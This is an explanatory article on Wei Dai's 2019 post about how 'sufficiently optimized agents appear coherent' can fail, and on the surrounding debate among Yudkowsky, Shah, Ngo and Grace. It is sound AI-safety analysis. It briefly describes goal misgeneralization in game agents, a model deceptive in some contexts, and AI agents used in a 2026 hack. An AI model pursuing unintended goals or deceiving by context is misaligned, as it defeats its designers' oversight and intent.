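# Wei Dai's three ways that "sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent" can be false

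## Yudkowsky's claim that strongly optimized agents look coherent

"Three ways that 'Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent' can be false" is a short post by Wei Dai, the computer engineer who proposed the early digital currency b-money. It appeared on 5 March 2019 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and on its research-focused sister site, the Alignment Forum. The post responds to the thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a sufficiently optimized agent will look to human observers as if it maximizes expected utility. Wei Dai names three ways this could fail: the agent meets situations that its optimization never covered, removing its incoherence takes more computation than it is worth, or the process that builds the agent favors keeping it incoherent. Other writers had recently called the thesis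 empty, and Wei Dai's list is partly a reply to them.

Yudkowsky set out the thesis in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about mathematics and AI. His argument uses vocabulary from decision theory.

### Utility and dominated behavior

In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company, or a program. It prefers one outcome to another if it would pick the first when it could have either. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone assigns a utility of 10 to attending a concert, 4 to an evening at home, and 0 to standing outside a sold-out hall. If the chance of getting a ticket is 50%, going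 out has an expected utility of 5, so they prefer it to staying home. If the chance drops to 30%, going out has an expected utility of 3, so they prefer to stay home.

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that chooses as if it calculated this sum for every option and took the option with the highest result, whether or not it does any arithmetic. An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. Coherence doesn't restrict what the agent wants, so a person who cares only about collecting bottle caps can be perfectly coherent.

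The best-known result in the area is a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved it in the 1940s, and it has four axioms. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Continuity means that if it ranks B between A and C, it is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C. Independence means that if it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of a third lottery is mixed into both. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does.

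That mathematical result gives nobody a reason to obey the axioms. The usual reason is that violating them makes an agent do worse. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, calls a strategy dominated if another strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Better and worse are judged by the agent's own preferences, so an observer can call behavior dominated without approving of the agent's goals. A money pump exposes such behavior through a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, notes that incoherence makes an agent choose badly in at least some situations, but that those situations may never arise.

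### The taxi rides and the penny switch

Yudkowsky adapts his first example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An agent in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco, so it pays $50 for a taxi there. Once in San Francisco, it would rather be in San Jose and pays another $50 to get there. In San Jose, it prefers Berkeley and pays $50 to go back. Each ride looks reasonable on its own, but the agent has spent $150 to end up where it started, and it may be ready to set off again.

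These preferences are intransitive, so no utility function fits them. Berkeley's utility would have to be lower than San Francisco's, San Francisco's lower than San Jose's, and San Jose's lower than Berkeley's. The round trip counts as a loss only if the agent wants something consistently, and Yudkowsky assumes that it has a stable preference for money, or for what money buys, alongside its inconsistent preferences for places. Staying in Berkeley then dominates the round trip. Yudkowsky notes that experimenters can reliably elicit inconsistent preferences from people, especially when they hide the circular choices among other questions.

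The second example is less obvious, because no single preference in it looks odd. It simplifies a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99, and people choose within each pair of gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | 10% | 0% | 90% |
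| 2A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2B | 91% | 0% | 9% |

Most people take 1A over 1B and 2B over 2A. Taking 1A makes sense for anyone who values the step from nothing to $1 million more than nine times as much as the step from $1 million to $5 million. But taking both 1A and 2B is inconsistent. Suppose nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility *a*, and $5 million has utility *b*. Taking 1A means that *a* is greater than 0.9*b*. Taking 2B means that 0.09*b* is greater than 0.1*a*, so 0.9*b* is greater than *a*, which contradicts the first inequality. Even if experimenters put each question to a different random half of their subjects, majorities for 1A and for 2B imply that some people would make both choices.

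Gamble 2A is a 10% chance of playing 1A, and 2B is a 10% chance of playing 1B, so independence requires the same ranking in both pairs. Economists at first took the Allais result as a sign that something might be wrong with the axioms. Yudkowsky replies by describing a device that charges an agent for violating independence.

A switch is set to "A", which gives the player gamble 2A. The player prefers 2B and pays a penny to throw the switch to "B". Someone then rolls the first die, which gives the tens digit. If it shows anything but 9, both gambles pay nothing. If it shows 9, "A" now gives $1 million for certain, while "B" gives a 90% chance of $5 million and a 10% chance of nothing. This is the same choice as the first pair of gambles, in which the player prefers A, so the player pays a second penny to throw the switch back. Leaving the switch at "A" throughout would have given the same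 prize in every case and saved one or two cents.

The money pump works on a player who takes each offer as it comes. A player who foresaw the second payment might refuse the first and lose nothing. So the example shows that acting on each preference when it applies can be dominated, but not that everyone with Allais preferences must lose money.

### Three premises

Yudkowsky's argument goes from examples like these to a prediction about advanced agents in general. It has three premises:

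1. Incoherence corresponds to dominated behavior.
2. Optimization that is strong and general enough removes dominated behavior when a better alternative is cheap to compute.
3. Humans should treat an agent as coherent if they can predict no violation of coherence in what it does.

Yudkowsky supports premise 1 with a large family of theorems, chiefly von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The Dutch book theorems play a similar role for beliefs. If an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, a bookmaker can sell it both and keep 20 cents whether or not it rains. Yudkowsky thinks no rival to probability theory and expected utility has comparable support from so many different theorems. The premise has since drawn heavy criticism, and a 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes it directly. Even on a charitable reading,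 the theorems show only that an agent can be made to lose, not that it will.

The optimization process in premise 2 is whatever shapes the agent, whether training, selection, its programmers, or its own changes to itself. Even an agent with a jumble of shifting drives may notice that it has just spent $150 on nothing and try to do otherwise next time. Programmers do not want to pay for their system to ride in circles. A learning algorithm that reinforces success will tend to reinforce a policy of skipping these rides, and natural selection would favor that policy too. Each process only has to detect particular losses and act against them, without using decision theory or aiming at rationality as such. Yudkowsky infers that the more optimization acts on an agent, the less of this wasteful behavior will remain.

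In premise 2, "strong" and "general" exclude a process that pushes hard in only one narrow domain. The clause about alternatives means that the process will remove a fault only if doing so takes a reasonable amount of computation. Yudkowsky also adds "other things being equal" throughout. Premise 2 is an expectation about what optimization tends to do when nobody knows the details of the process, not a theorem, regardless of the standing of the theorems behind premise 1.

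### Why the claim is about appearances

Yudkowsky rejects the simpler thesis that strongly optimized agents *are* coherent, because perfect coherence would take more computation than any real agent has. That thesis would drop the third premise.

His illustration uses the rule that two statements cannot be more likely to both be true than one of them is alone. Let A be a mathematical theorem that the agent has not yet proved, and B a lemma that would help a great deal in proving it. Someone asks the agent how likely A is, and after some thought it answers, say, 30%. They then ask how likely it is that A and B are both true. The mention of B draws the agent's attention to a promising way to prove A, and it answers 40%. It has given "A and B" a higher probability than it gave A, without receiving any outside evidence. The agent never held both opinions at the same moment, and if asked about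 A again, it would now give a higher figure. Still, a human who kept a record of its answers could point to the inconsistency. To rule out every such case, an agent would have to see all the logical consequences of its beliefs at once.

Yudkowsky sees two ways to keep the thesis in spite of this. The first is that there might be some limited form of rationality, including a theory of uncertainty about logical facts, that advanced agents would strictly obey as far as humans could tell. He finds this plausible, but nobody can yet specify that form, so he advises against resting practical conclusions on it. He prefers the second, which is that humans will not be able to name in advance any specific, large violation that the agent will commit. He reasons that if humans can easily work out that the agent will fall into some trap, the agent can too, and that a violation large enough for humans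 to care about will also do enough damage to be worth repairing. Shah briefly gives the same reasoning, that a superintelligent agent could notice any failure that people could notice in it, and then questions how useful the argument is.

Strong chess engines make mistakes that a stronger engine can find afterwards. But an amateur playing against one can't predict which of its moves will be mistakes, and does best to plan as though none will be. Yudkowsky's thesis is likewise relative to the observer, and it allows for plenty of incoherence that only a more powerful mind could foresee.

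The remaining step, premise 3, goes from "we can predict no violation" to "we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent". Yudkowsky calls it an implicit assumption. He knew of no relevant case where it fails, but granted that such a case would be a hole in the argument.

### Exceptions that Yudkowsky allows

The Arbital entry's most important concession concerns premise 2. Some kind of optimization might be enough to produce a highly capable agent yet be certain to overlook a particular form of incoherence, in which case an agent with that flaw could exist. Yudkowsky adds that the agent's optimization of itself must also tolerate the flaw, or the agent will remove it once it can. A designer who wanted an incoherent agent would therefore have to account for both the optimization that produces the agent and the optimization that the agent later applies to itself and to any other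 agents it builds.

Some incoherence might also be harmless. If a quirk does the agent no harm, removing it is not worth even a tiny amount of computing, and humans might then predict the quirk with confidence. But they could not exploit it, because no sequence of offers would bring the agent to an outcome it likes less than its best one, or get it to spend resources it would otherwise have kept.

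There may also be something better than probability theory and decision theory, still undiscovered. Yudkowsky thinks our species is too young to rule this out. Its existence would help little in predicting an agent's mistakes, because the forecaster would need to know what the better method was, and the method would have to lead its user into something like the taxi loop. He takes the possibility more seriously when considering safety. An advanced agent cannot run the full theories and must approximate them, so a development plan should not end in catastrophe if the approximation is of an unfamiliar kind.

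Finally, an agent might be powerful without being highly optimized. Yudkowsky's companion Arbital entry, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, gives two independent reasons to doubt this. The practical ways of making a powerful agent tend to involve a lot of optimization, and an agent that became powerful some other way would probably then optimize itself. To avoid both, developers would have to run existing algorithms with enormous computing power, then prevent the resulting agent from modifying itself or creating other agents. Yudkowsky expects prevention to be the harder part.

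The original Arbital site showed the probabilities that Yudkowsky assigned to his claims. According to commenters on LessWrong, he gave 85% to the thesis that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent and 75% to the companion claim about powerful agents. If the two are independent, the probability that an agent is both highly optimized and coherent in appearance is about 64%. This figure deserves little weight because it is unclear what the two probabilities measure. The commenter who reported the 85% could not tell whether Yudkowsky meant a universal argument that might contain an error or a tendency with known exceptions. In the discussion of the 75%, another participant would have gone above 95% on an intuitive reading, since nobody finds a powerful agent by chance, but then wondered what "optimized" meant. Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths, for example, is already very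 well optimized for its job.

These probabilities also affect how much a safety plan may assume. Yudkowsky writes that if the probability is high, people should stop picturing advanced agents as visibly incoherent in specific ways. If it is not extremely high, a plan should rely on a future agent's coherence only when the plan has other safeguards, and an incoherent design remains possible, though difficult, for anyone who finds a reason to want one.

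Wei Dai quotes Yudkowsky's concession about an optimization pressure that overlooks some form of incoherence, and takes it as evidence that Yudkowsky never meant the argument to be airtight or the thesis to hold universally. On that reading, a list of exceptions does not refute Yudkowsky. Wei Dai presents the three exceptions as a useful way to frame some recent ideas in AI safety, and does not claim that there are only three.

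## The objection that the claim is empty, and Wei Dai's answer

A few months before Wei Dai's post, Rohin Shah argued that, without further assumptions, every possible agent counts as an expected-utility maximizer. If so, the thesis that strongly optimized agents look like expected-utility maximizers could never be wrong without those assumptions, and Wei Dai would have no exceptions to list.

### Shah's construction

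A policy is a rule that fixes which action an agent takes after every possible history, meaning everything that has happened so far. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah takes an arbitrary policy and builds a utility function from it:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, the most it can get, and an agent that departs from it gets less. So the policy maximizes *U*, whatever the policy is. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that it needs an adjustment if the agent can stop running. Suppose the policy has a robot switch itself off at step 10, for a total of 10. A robot that departs from the policy at step 10 but otherwise follows it until step 100 gets 99. If *U* instead gives 0 from the first departure onward, the second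 robot gets 9, and the original policy is best again.

Shah's main example is a robot that constantly twitches because a random number generator drives its motors, not because it is trying to twitch. A machine that tried to twitch as much as possible might guard against breakdowns and gather resources, which the random robot does not do. Shah agrees that a superintelligent machine of that kind would be a threat. If the random robot breaks down, the utility function built from its behavior assigns the highest utility to breaking down at that moment. Shah also describes an agent that always takes the action starting with the letter "A". Both agents maximize expected utility for some function, and there is no particular way to exploit them, since they hardly seem to have preferences.

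None of this contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Shah regards as a way to describe choices compactly. With 10 outcomes, a full record of an agent's choices covers 45 pairs, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 10 outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, yet 10 numbers still describe every choice of an agent that obeys the axioms. The theorem does not restrict what the numbers are, or what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is an entire history of the universe, the history that actually happens can have utility 1 and every other history 0. Shah therefore objects that the standard is too easy to meet, whereas *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows a penalty for failing to meet it.

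Shah concludes that an agent's intelligence alone does not imply that it has goals. He uses "goal-directed" intuitively, for behavior that looks to people like the pursuit of a goal. He does not conclude that advanced AI will lack goals. He agrees that no one would build a superintelligent twitching robot, and he expects an agent with an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. But these are facts about what people build, and he wants people who argue that AI is dangerous to say openly that they rely on such facts. He also suggests that people could try to avoid some of those dangers by building capable systems that are not goal-directed.

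Ronny Fernandez accepted the logic but thought it missed a connection. His *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, from December 2019, asks when it is a good idea to model something as a maximizer. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over, and one that models the whole world and then looks for the action with the highest *U* would be longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, the maximizer model is more efficient, because asking what a player who wants to win would do is much easier than working through the code by hand. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed when the maximizer model is the more efficient one. Shah replied that this proves too much as an argument about danger. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't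 worry that it will take over the world.

### Ngo's states and trajectories

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, tried to define coherence so that Yudkowsky's thesis would be precise and could turn out to be false. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he explains that this is difficult because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern hypothetical choices at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's thesis concerns what observers see an agent do over time. Ngo considers two ways to extend the axioms, which differ in what they treat as an outcome.

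In one version, an outcome is a state, a snapshot of the universe at an instant. Each state *s* has some fixed value *r*(*s*), and its total value also includes what the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible:

*V*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + the highest expected *V* of the next state, over all available actions.

A coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected value, and the past matters to it only as information about the present and the future. In the other version, an outcome is a trajectory, the entire course of the universe, and the agent's preferences about the future may depend on the past in any way.

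If outcomes are states, the agent in the taxi circle is incoherent, provided it could have stayed put at each stop, because no values for the states fit its payments. If outcomes are trajectories, the agent may prefer histories in which it rides in a circle. Shah's construction then applies to every possible sequence of actions, so no behavior is incoherent. Since Yudkowsky offers the circle as an example of incoherence, Ngo infers that he can't have meant trajectories.

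But defining goals over states excludes some goals that seem reasonable. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world contains enough information to settle whether they succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in full and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo thinks people also care about trajectories when they follow moral rules or try to act virtuously, as almost everyone does some of the time. No coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states instead.

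Even if preferences are only over states, the taxi rides may not count as incoherent. The agent that returns to Berkeley is older and remembers the trip, so it is not in the state that it left. Every choice it made was between new states, and values that distinguish states finely enough can fit all of those choices. People ignore such details when they judge each other, but the axioms include no rule for which details to ignore. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, an onlooker will call that inconsistent, although only the second offer leads to having an ice cream and remembering a refusal.

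In a revised version of the post, Ngo added that an agent indifferent between all outcomes can do anything and remain coherent. Another commenter answered that two outcomes will almost never have exactly the same value if one draws the values at random from a continuous distribution, but agreed that ruling out such ties is still somewhat subjective. Beliefs cause a similar problem, because an observer who sees only a limited number of actions can always find some bizarre set of initial beliefs that would justify them.

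To save the thesis, one would have to group states by the features humans find important, then require reasonable initial beliefs and not too much indifference. Ngo objects that the mathematical arguments do not cover a definition with such vague terms. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later noted on the post that he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's general argument.

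### Wei Dai's coarse-grained outcomes

Wei Dai replied in a comment on Ngo's post, starting with why incoherence would be expected to disappear. On Wei Dai's reading of Yudkowsky, an optimization process tends to detect and fix incoherent behavior because that behavior leads to a clear loss by the process's own criterion. The outcomes that matter are therefore the ones that the process can tell apart and that its criterion ranks differently.

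Wei Dai proposes sorting whole trajectories into groups. Two trajectories belong to the same group if no optimization process in our light cone (the part of the universe that we could affect or that could affect us) is likely to distinguish between them in any way. Each group counts as one outcome, and a utility function assigns one number to each. Wei Dai adds that decision theorists commonly use such coarse-grained outcomes rather than complete descriptions of the universe.

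Let *t* be a trajectory in which a robot twitches in a random sequence *R*, and let *t*′ be the same trajectory except that the robot twitches in another random sequence, *R*′. Shah's construction needs a utility function that assigns the maximum utility to *t* and less to *t*′. But no programmer, training method, or selection process is likely to distinguish between *R* and *R*′. So *t* and *t*′ belong to the same group and must have the same utility. No utility function over these outcomes can favor all and only the trajectories in which the robot follows *R*, so Shah's construction fails.

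The grouping also avoids several of Ngo's problems with states. Having readers for a thousand years can be an outcome, because people care about such things and the groups contain whole histories. A slight change in the sun's position does not create a new outcome. Indifference remains a problem, because a function that gives every group the same number still makes all behavior optimal, including the robot's. One must also assume that the agent cares about some differences between groups.

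The taxi circle shows another limit of the repair. Programmers do care about $150, so histories with and without the circle belong to different groups, but a utility function can still rank the circle higher. Ruling that out requires Wei Dai's starting point, that the process shaping the agent treats the wasted fares as a loss and corrects it. The repair therefore gives the thesis content only when combined with a claim about what optimization processes select for.

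Ngo replied to that combination by quoting a passage in which Shah says that an argument about which agents anyone would build is an argument from empirical facts. Ngo thought that coherence arguments don't help very much once someone relies on such facts to predict an agent's goals. Wei Dai answered only the criticism that opened Ngo's post, that any behavior maximizes some utility function. He said that a reasonable reading of Yudkowsky's thesis escapes this criticism. He was unsure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky wanted to draw, and asked for places where Yudkowsky had drawn it.

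Shah took Yudkowsky's conclusion to be that any intelligent agent must be an expected-utility maximizer. If so, the only way to influence a superintelligent AI would be through its utility function, since mathematics would determine everything else, and safety researchers could discard any method that works differently. Wei Dai answered that Yudkowsky had explicitly denied this claim about intelligent agents. Yudkowsky's thesis is about highly optimized agents, and he allows that an agent could be intelligent without being highly optimized. Shah accepted that he might have missed a distinction, though he wasn't sure what it was meant to capture. He would still have bet at even odds that he had the gist of Yudkowsky's view, and he thought the belief was common enough among people who work on AI safety to be worth refuting whether or not Yudkowsky held it.

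Shah's construction refutes an inference from intelligence alone. Yudkowsky's premises also include a process that removes waste, which the construction doesn't address. But that process is an empirical matter, as Ngo said, and no theorem about preferences describes it. One later commenter on Ngo's post argued that the formal difficulties hardly matter, since nobody expects a superintelligent AI to be predictably stupid in the way the taxi rider is. What such an AI cares about would then be broader than states but narrower than all trajectories. Ngo replied that no one had shown that the theorem has important implications where its assumptions are false, and that violating the axioms might be the best strategy for an agent that follows moral rules.

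Shah accepts that coherence theorems make real predictions once someone says what counts as a resource, which he agrees is often easy for a particular system. He said this in a later discussion of his post, after a reviewer remarked that limited resources are everywhere and that even an *E. coli* bacterium searching for food has to use them efficiently. Shah was objecting to an abstract argument that mentions only the agent's intelligence.

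### Coherence as a force

Two years after Ngo's post, Katja Grace argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the theorems can matter without proving anything about a particular agent. Grace grants that rationality does not dictate what anyone wants. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may just have wanted to visit Paris, rather than having fallen for a money pump. But if every behavior is compatible with coherence, it follows only that coherence rules none out. It may still make some behaviors much more likely than others.

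Grace also distinguishes between looking coherent and being coherent. An observer watching a creature called Alex twitch on the ground can invent a utility function that Alex maximizes, but Alex may have real preferences that conflict. If Alex can notice the conflict and change itself, it has a reason to do so, and its behavior will then change. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a rest, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple is likely to agree on a destination and drive off.

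In a more practical example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. The program might have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs these aims differently at each step, then it has a reason to change based on its own preferences. Its makers and users have the same reason to change it, and competition may favor programs that don't make such mistakes.

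Grace expects this pressure to make agents more goal-directed on the whole. A creature that sometimes values a red ball at 10 blue balls and sometimes at 15 is more likely to settle on 12 than to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It then behaves much as before but wastes less, so it pursues its aims more effectively. Grace does not know how strong the pressure is. Humans' answers to the Allais gambles show that the pressure has not made them coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and it may not apply at all to a system without anything like preferences.

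Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He thinks the argument works if an agent already cares about reasonably simple things, but that assumption already makes the agent goal-directed. Grace then proposed a distinction between weakly having goals (having some drive toward something at least some of the time) and strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Coherence would push agents from weak goals to strong ones, and Shah's objection would apply to the earlier step, from intelligence to weak goals. Shah called this basically right. He doubted, for instance, that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Rob Bensinger suggested changing "imply" to "entail" in Shah's title, since people often use "imply" for something that is merely likely, and the post now has that title. AI Impacts' summary page *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior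 of advanced AI?* (2021), which Shah approved, reports that systems that are at least minimally goal-directed to begin with face some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goal-directedness.

Ngo was harder to satisfy. Grace's argument needs preferences inside the agent that are distinct from its behavior, and he noted that Grace's attempt to define them again refers to how the agent tends to act. He said that nobody yet knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximizer, though he did not call the argument false. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. Health points are clearly related to health, and one can prove theorems about them, but they don't explain how a body works. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a system of health points that worked for real patients would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first, even if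 it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed about setting priorities, but thought that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would do badly, and that people who design AI in terms of utilities make a similar mistake.

Ngo's objection is serious for anyone who wants to measure the pressure or predict where it leads. It matters less in the gym example, because the makers and users can see the wasted dollar without a theory of how the program works inside.

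### The exchange of 2026

The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's post. One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, since the reply refers to the commenter's past writings on the topic, said that Shah's objection missed how the argument works. The commenter gave the example of an agent that pays a penny for each step of a circular trade in fruit, the same fault as the taxi rider's. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some results more than others, will penalize such circles if it grades later outcomes, and evolution selects against them in organisms. One can describe an agent with an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference. The commenter also cited that year's hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arguing that AI agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been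 too incoherent to carry it out.

Another participant answered that the argument was valid but had two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the argument has to include a reason why. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously, for example by gathering power and resources. Shah's point is only that the argument needs the first part, which the commenter had now supplied by describing how people train AI. This participant strongly expects future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees it, and the participant considers that gap important for efforts to make AI safe.

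Wei Dai's 2019 repair also appealed to the optimization process, but used it to determine which histories count as different outcomes, whereas the 2026 argument uses it to determine which preferences survive training. Wei Dai's grouping of histories rules out a preference for *R* over *R*′, because nobody cares about the difference, but still allows a preference for riding taxis in circles. Reinforcement learning that deducts the fares would remove the preference for taxi circles, but need not remove a habit of twitching in the order *R* if the habit doesn't reduce the reward. So the two arguments complement each other, and both depend on what the process rewards. If the training instead rewarded an agent for following a prescribed route from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back, regardless of cost, it would reinforce the circle.

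## Unfamiliar situations and costly computation

Wei Dai's first two exceptions each start from one of the two qualifications in Premise 2 of Yudkowsky's argument. In Arbital's wording, the optimization must be "general enough" to remove dominated behavior reliably, and the behavior must have "cheaply computable alternatives". An agent can therefore stay incoherent in situations that its optimization never reached, or where computing a better behavior would use more resources than the incoherence wastes.

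### Situations that the optimization missed

A distributional shift is a difference between the situations that shaped an agent and those it meets later. Wei Dai points out that even a very powerful process can't test an agent on every possible sequence of inputs. If an agent gets one of 10 possible inputs at each of 30 steps, there are 10^30 sequences, and a billion tests a second for a billion years would cover about one in 30,000 of them. Training needn't cover everything, because an agent can apply what it learns to similar cases. But some situations will resemble nothing in the training, and the people or processes doing the optimizing may give no weight to many of them. A fault like the taxi rider's can survive in those situations because it never put the agent at a disadvantage.

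Wei Dai cites a related argument by Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, from *Modeling the capabilities of advanced AI systems as episodic reinforcement learning*. Episodic reinforcement learning divides training into separate episodes and scores the agent's behavior in each. Taylor argues that if a new episode resembles the training episodes, the trained policy should act like a rational agent maximizing its expected score. If it didn't, a policy that did would have a higher expected score in the new episode. Since the episodes are alike, that policy would also have scored higher in training, and training should have selected it instead.

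This argument assumes that training finds the best available policy and that later episodes resemble the training episodes. Suppose two policies score the same except in one rare kind of episode, where the second loses 10 points by trading in a circle. If 1% of training episodes are of that kind, the second policy's average is 0.1 points lower, so training favors the first only slightly. If no training episodes are of that kind, the two policies score the same in training. But if half of all later episodes are, the second policy will lose an average of 5 points per episode. Taylor explained in the comments that episodes supply many training examples, which allow statistical guarantees about performance, whereas there are far too few examples of long-term plans that worked or failed. The argument therefore gives the least support to coherence over long-term plans.

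Wei Dai adds the caveat that an agent optimized for a broad enough range of situations could become an explicit expected-utility maximizer, which would keep maximizing in unfamiliar situations. An agent that learns a general procedure for predicting outcomes and scoring them can apply it in places it has never seen, just as a student who learns long multiplication, rather than memorizing the multiplication table up to 12 × 12, can multiply 47 by 83. But training tested the agent's scores only on outcomes that came up, so its utility function may be highly unpredictable elsewhere. Wei Dai considers humans a good example.

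### Coherent pursuit of the wrong goal

Experiments with game-playing agents soon produced behavior close to what Wei Dai's caveat describes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in situations that differ from its training. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

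Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment but lets the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of a level during training, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

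In a maze game, the agent needed more variety in training. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there, and it relied on location until the cheese's range in training was quite large. In another maze, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless and the delay lowered its time-discounted score.

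The designers see this as waste, but it isn't dominated behavior if the agent prefers having more keys, whereas the taxi rider ends up worse off by its own preferences. The researchers' formal definition allows for this difference. It compares two explanations of the path an agent takes: that the agent is pursuing some reward, or that it is a device following some policy without a goal. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible rewards or devices and weighted by their prior plausibility. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low and the goal-based explanation gives the path a higher average probability. This is close to Fernandez's proposal to call a system goal-directed when modeling it as a maximizer is more efficient.

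A system can also look coherent without having a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its moves and another, the critic, that predicted future reward. The first learned to move right, while the critic learned to predict high reward at a particular location.

The type of failure seems to depend on how varied the training is. Langosco and colleagues note that with too little variety, reinforcement learning agents tend to memorize simple sequences of actions that fail after a shift. With enough variety to learn robust skills, an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal. This fits both Wei Dai's exception and the caveat. But the new levels kept the rules of the old ones, so the experiments can't show what a more advanced agent would do in a much stranger environment.

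Recent work on language models also shows that training can strongly change behavior in some contexts without generalizing to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score there, but not its results in separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Neither finding measures coherence, because a model that is honest in one context and deceptive in another could still be maximizing a single utility function that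 treats the contexts differently.

### When a repair costs more than the fault

Wei Dai's second exception builds on a safety proposal by Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large set of services for bounded tasks. He argues that stronger optimization can make AI less capable and therefore less dangerous when a task has limits in space, time, and scope, and when the designers penalize resource use and side effects. People often assume the opposite. An efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because abilities that don't serve the task use up resources.

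If computation is penalized heavily enough, strong optimization will also limit how much planning a system does outside its task. Some harmful plans then never arise, including ones that nobody thought to forbid. Designers can choose the penalty to shape the system they want, so it need not match the market price of computing.

Drexler is discussing abilities outside a system's task, and Wei Dai extends the point to incoherence. When computing takes a lot of resources, removing some incoherent behavior will often use more resources than it saves.

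Suppose a purchasing program falls into a cycle of trades once in 1,000 decisions and loses 1 cent each time. The average loss is $0.00001 per decision. A check that would catch every cycle costs $0.0001 per decision, ten times what it would save. A process that minimizes total cost will leave the program as it is until the price of the check falls more than tenfold. If the designers count every dollar of computing as $1,000 for safety, the price has to fall more than 10,000-fold.

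These figures depend on how often the cycle comes up. If a seller discovers the flaw and offers the cycle at every decision, the loss rises to 1 cent per decision, a hundred times the market price of the check. So a change in the program's surroundings can make a repair worthwhile even if computing gets no cheaper. The developers might instead retrain the program once rather than check each decision. At the original rate of loss, $1,000 of retraining would pay for itself after 100 million decisions, which a widely used program could reach.

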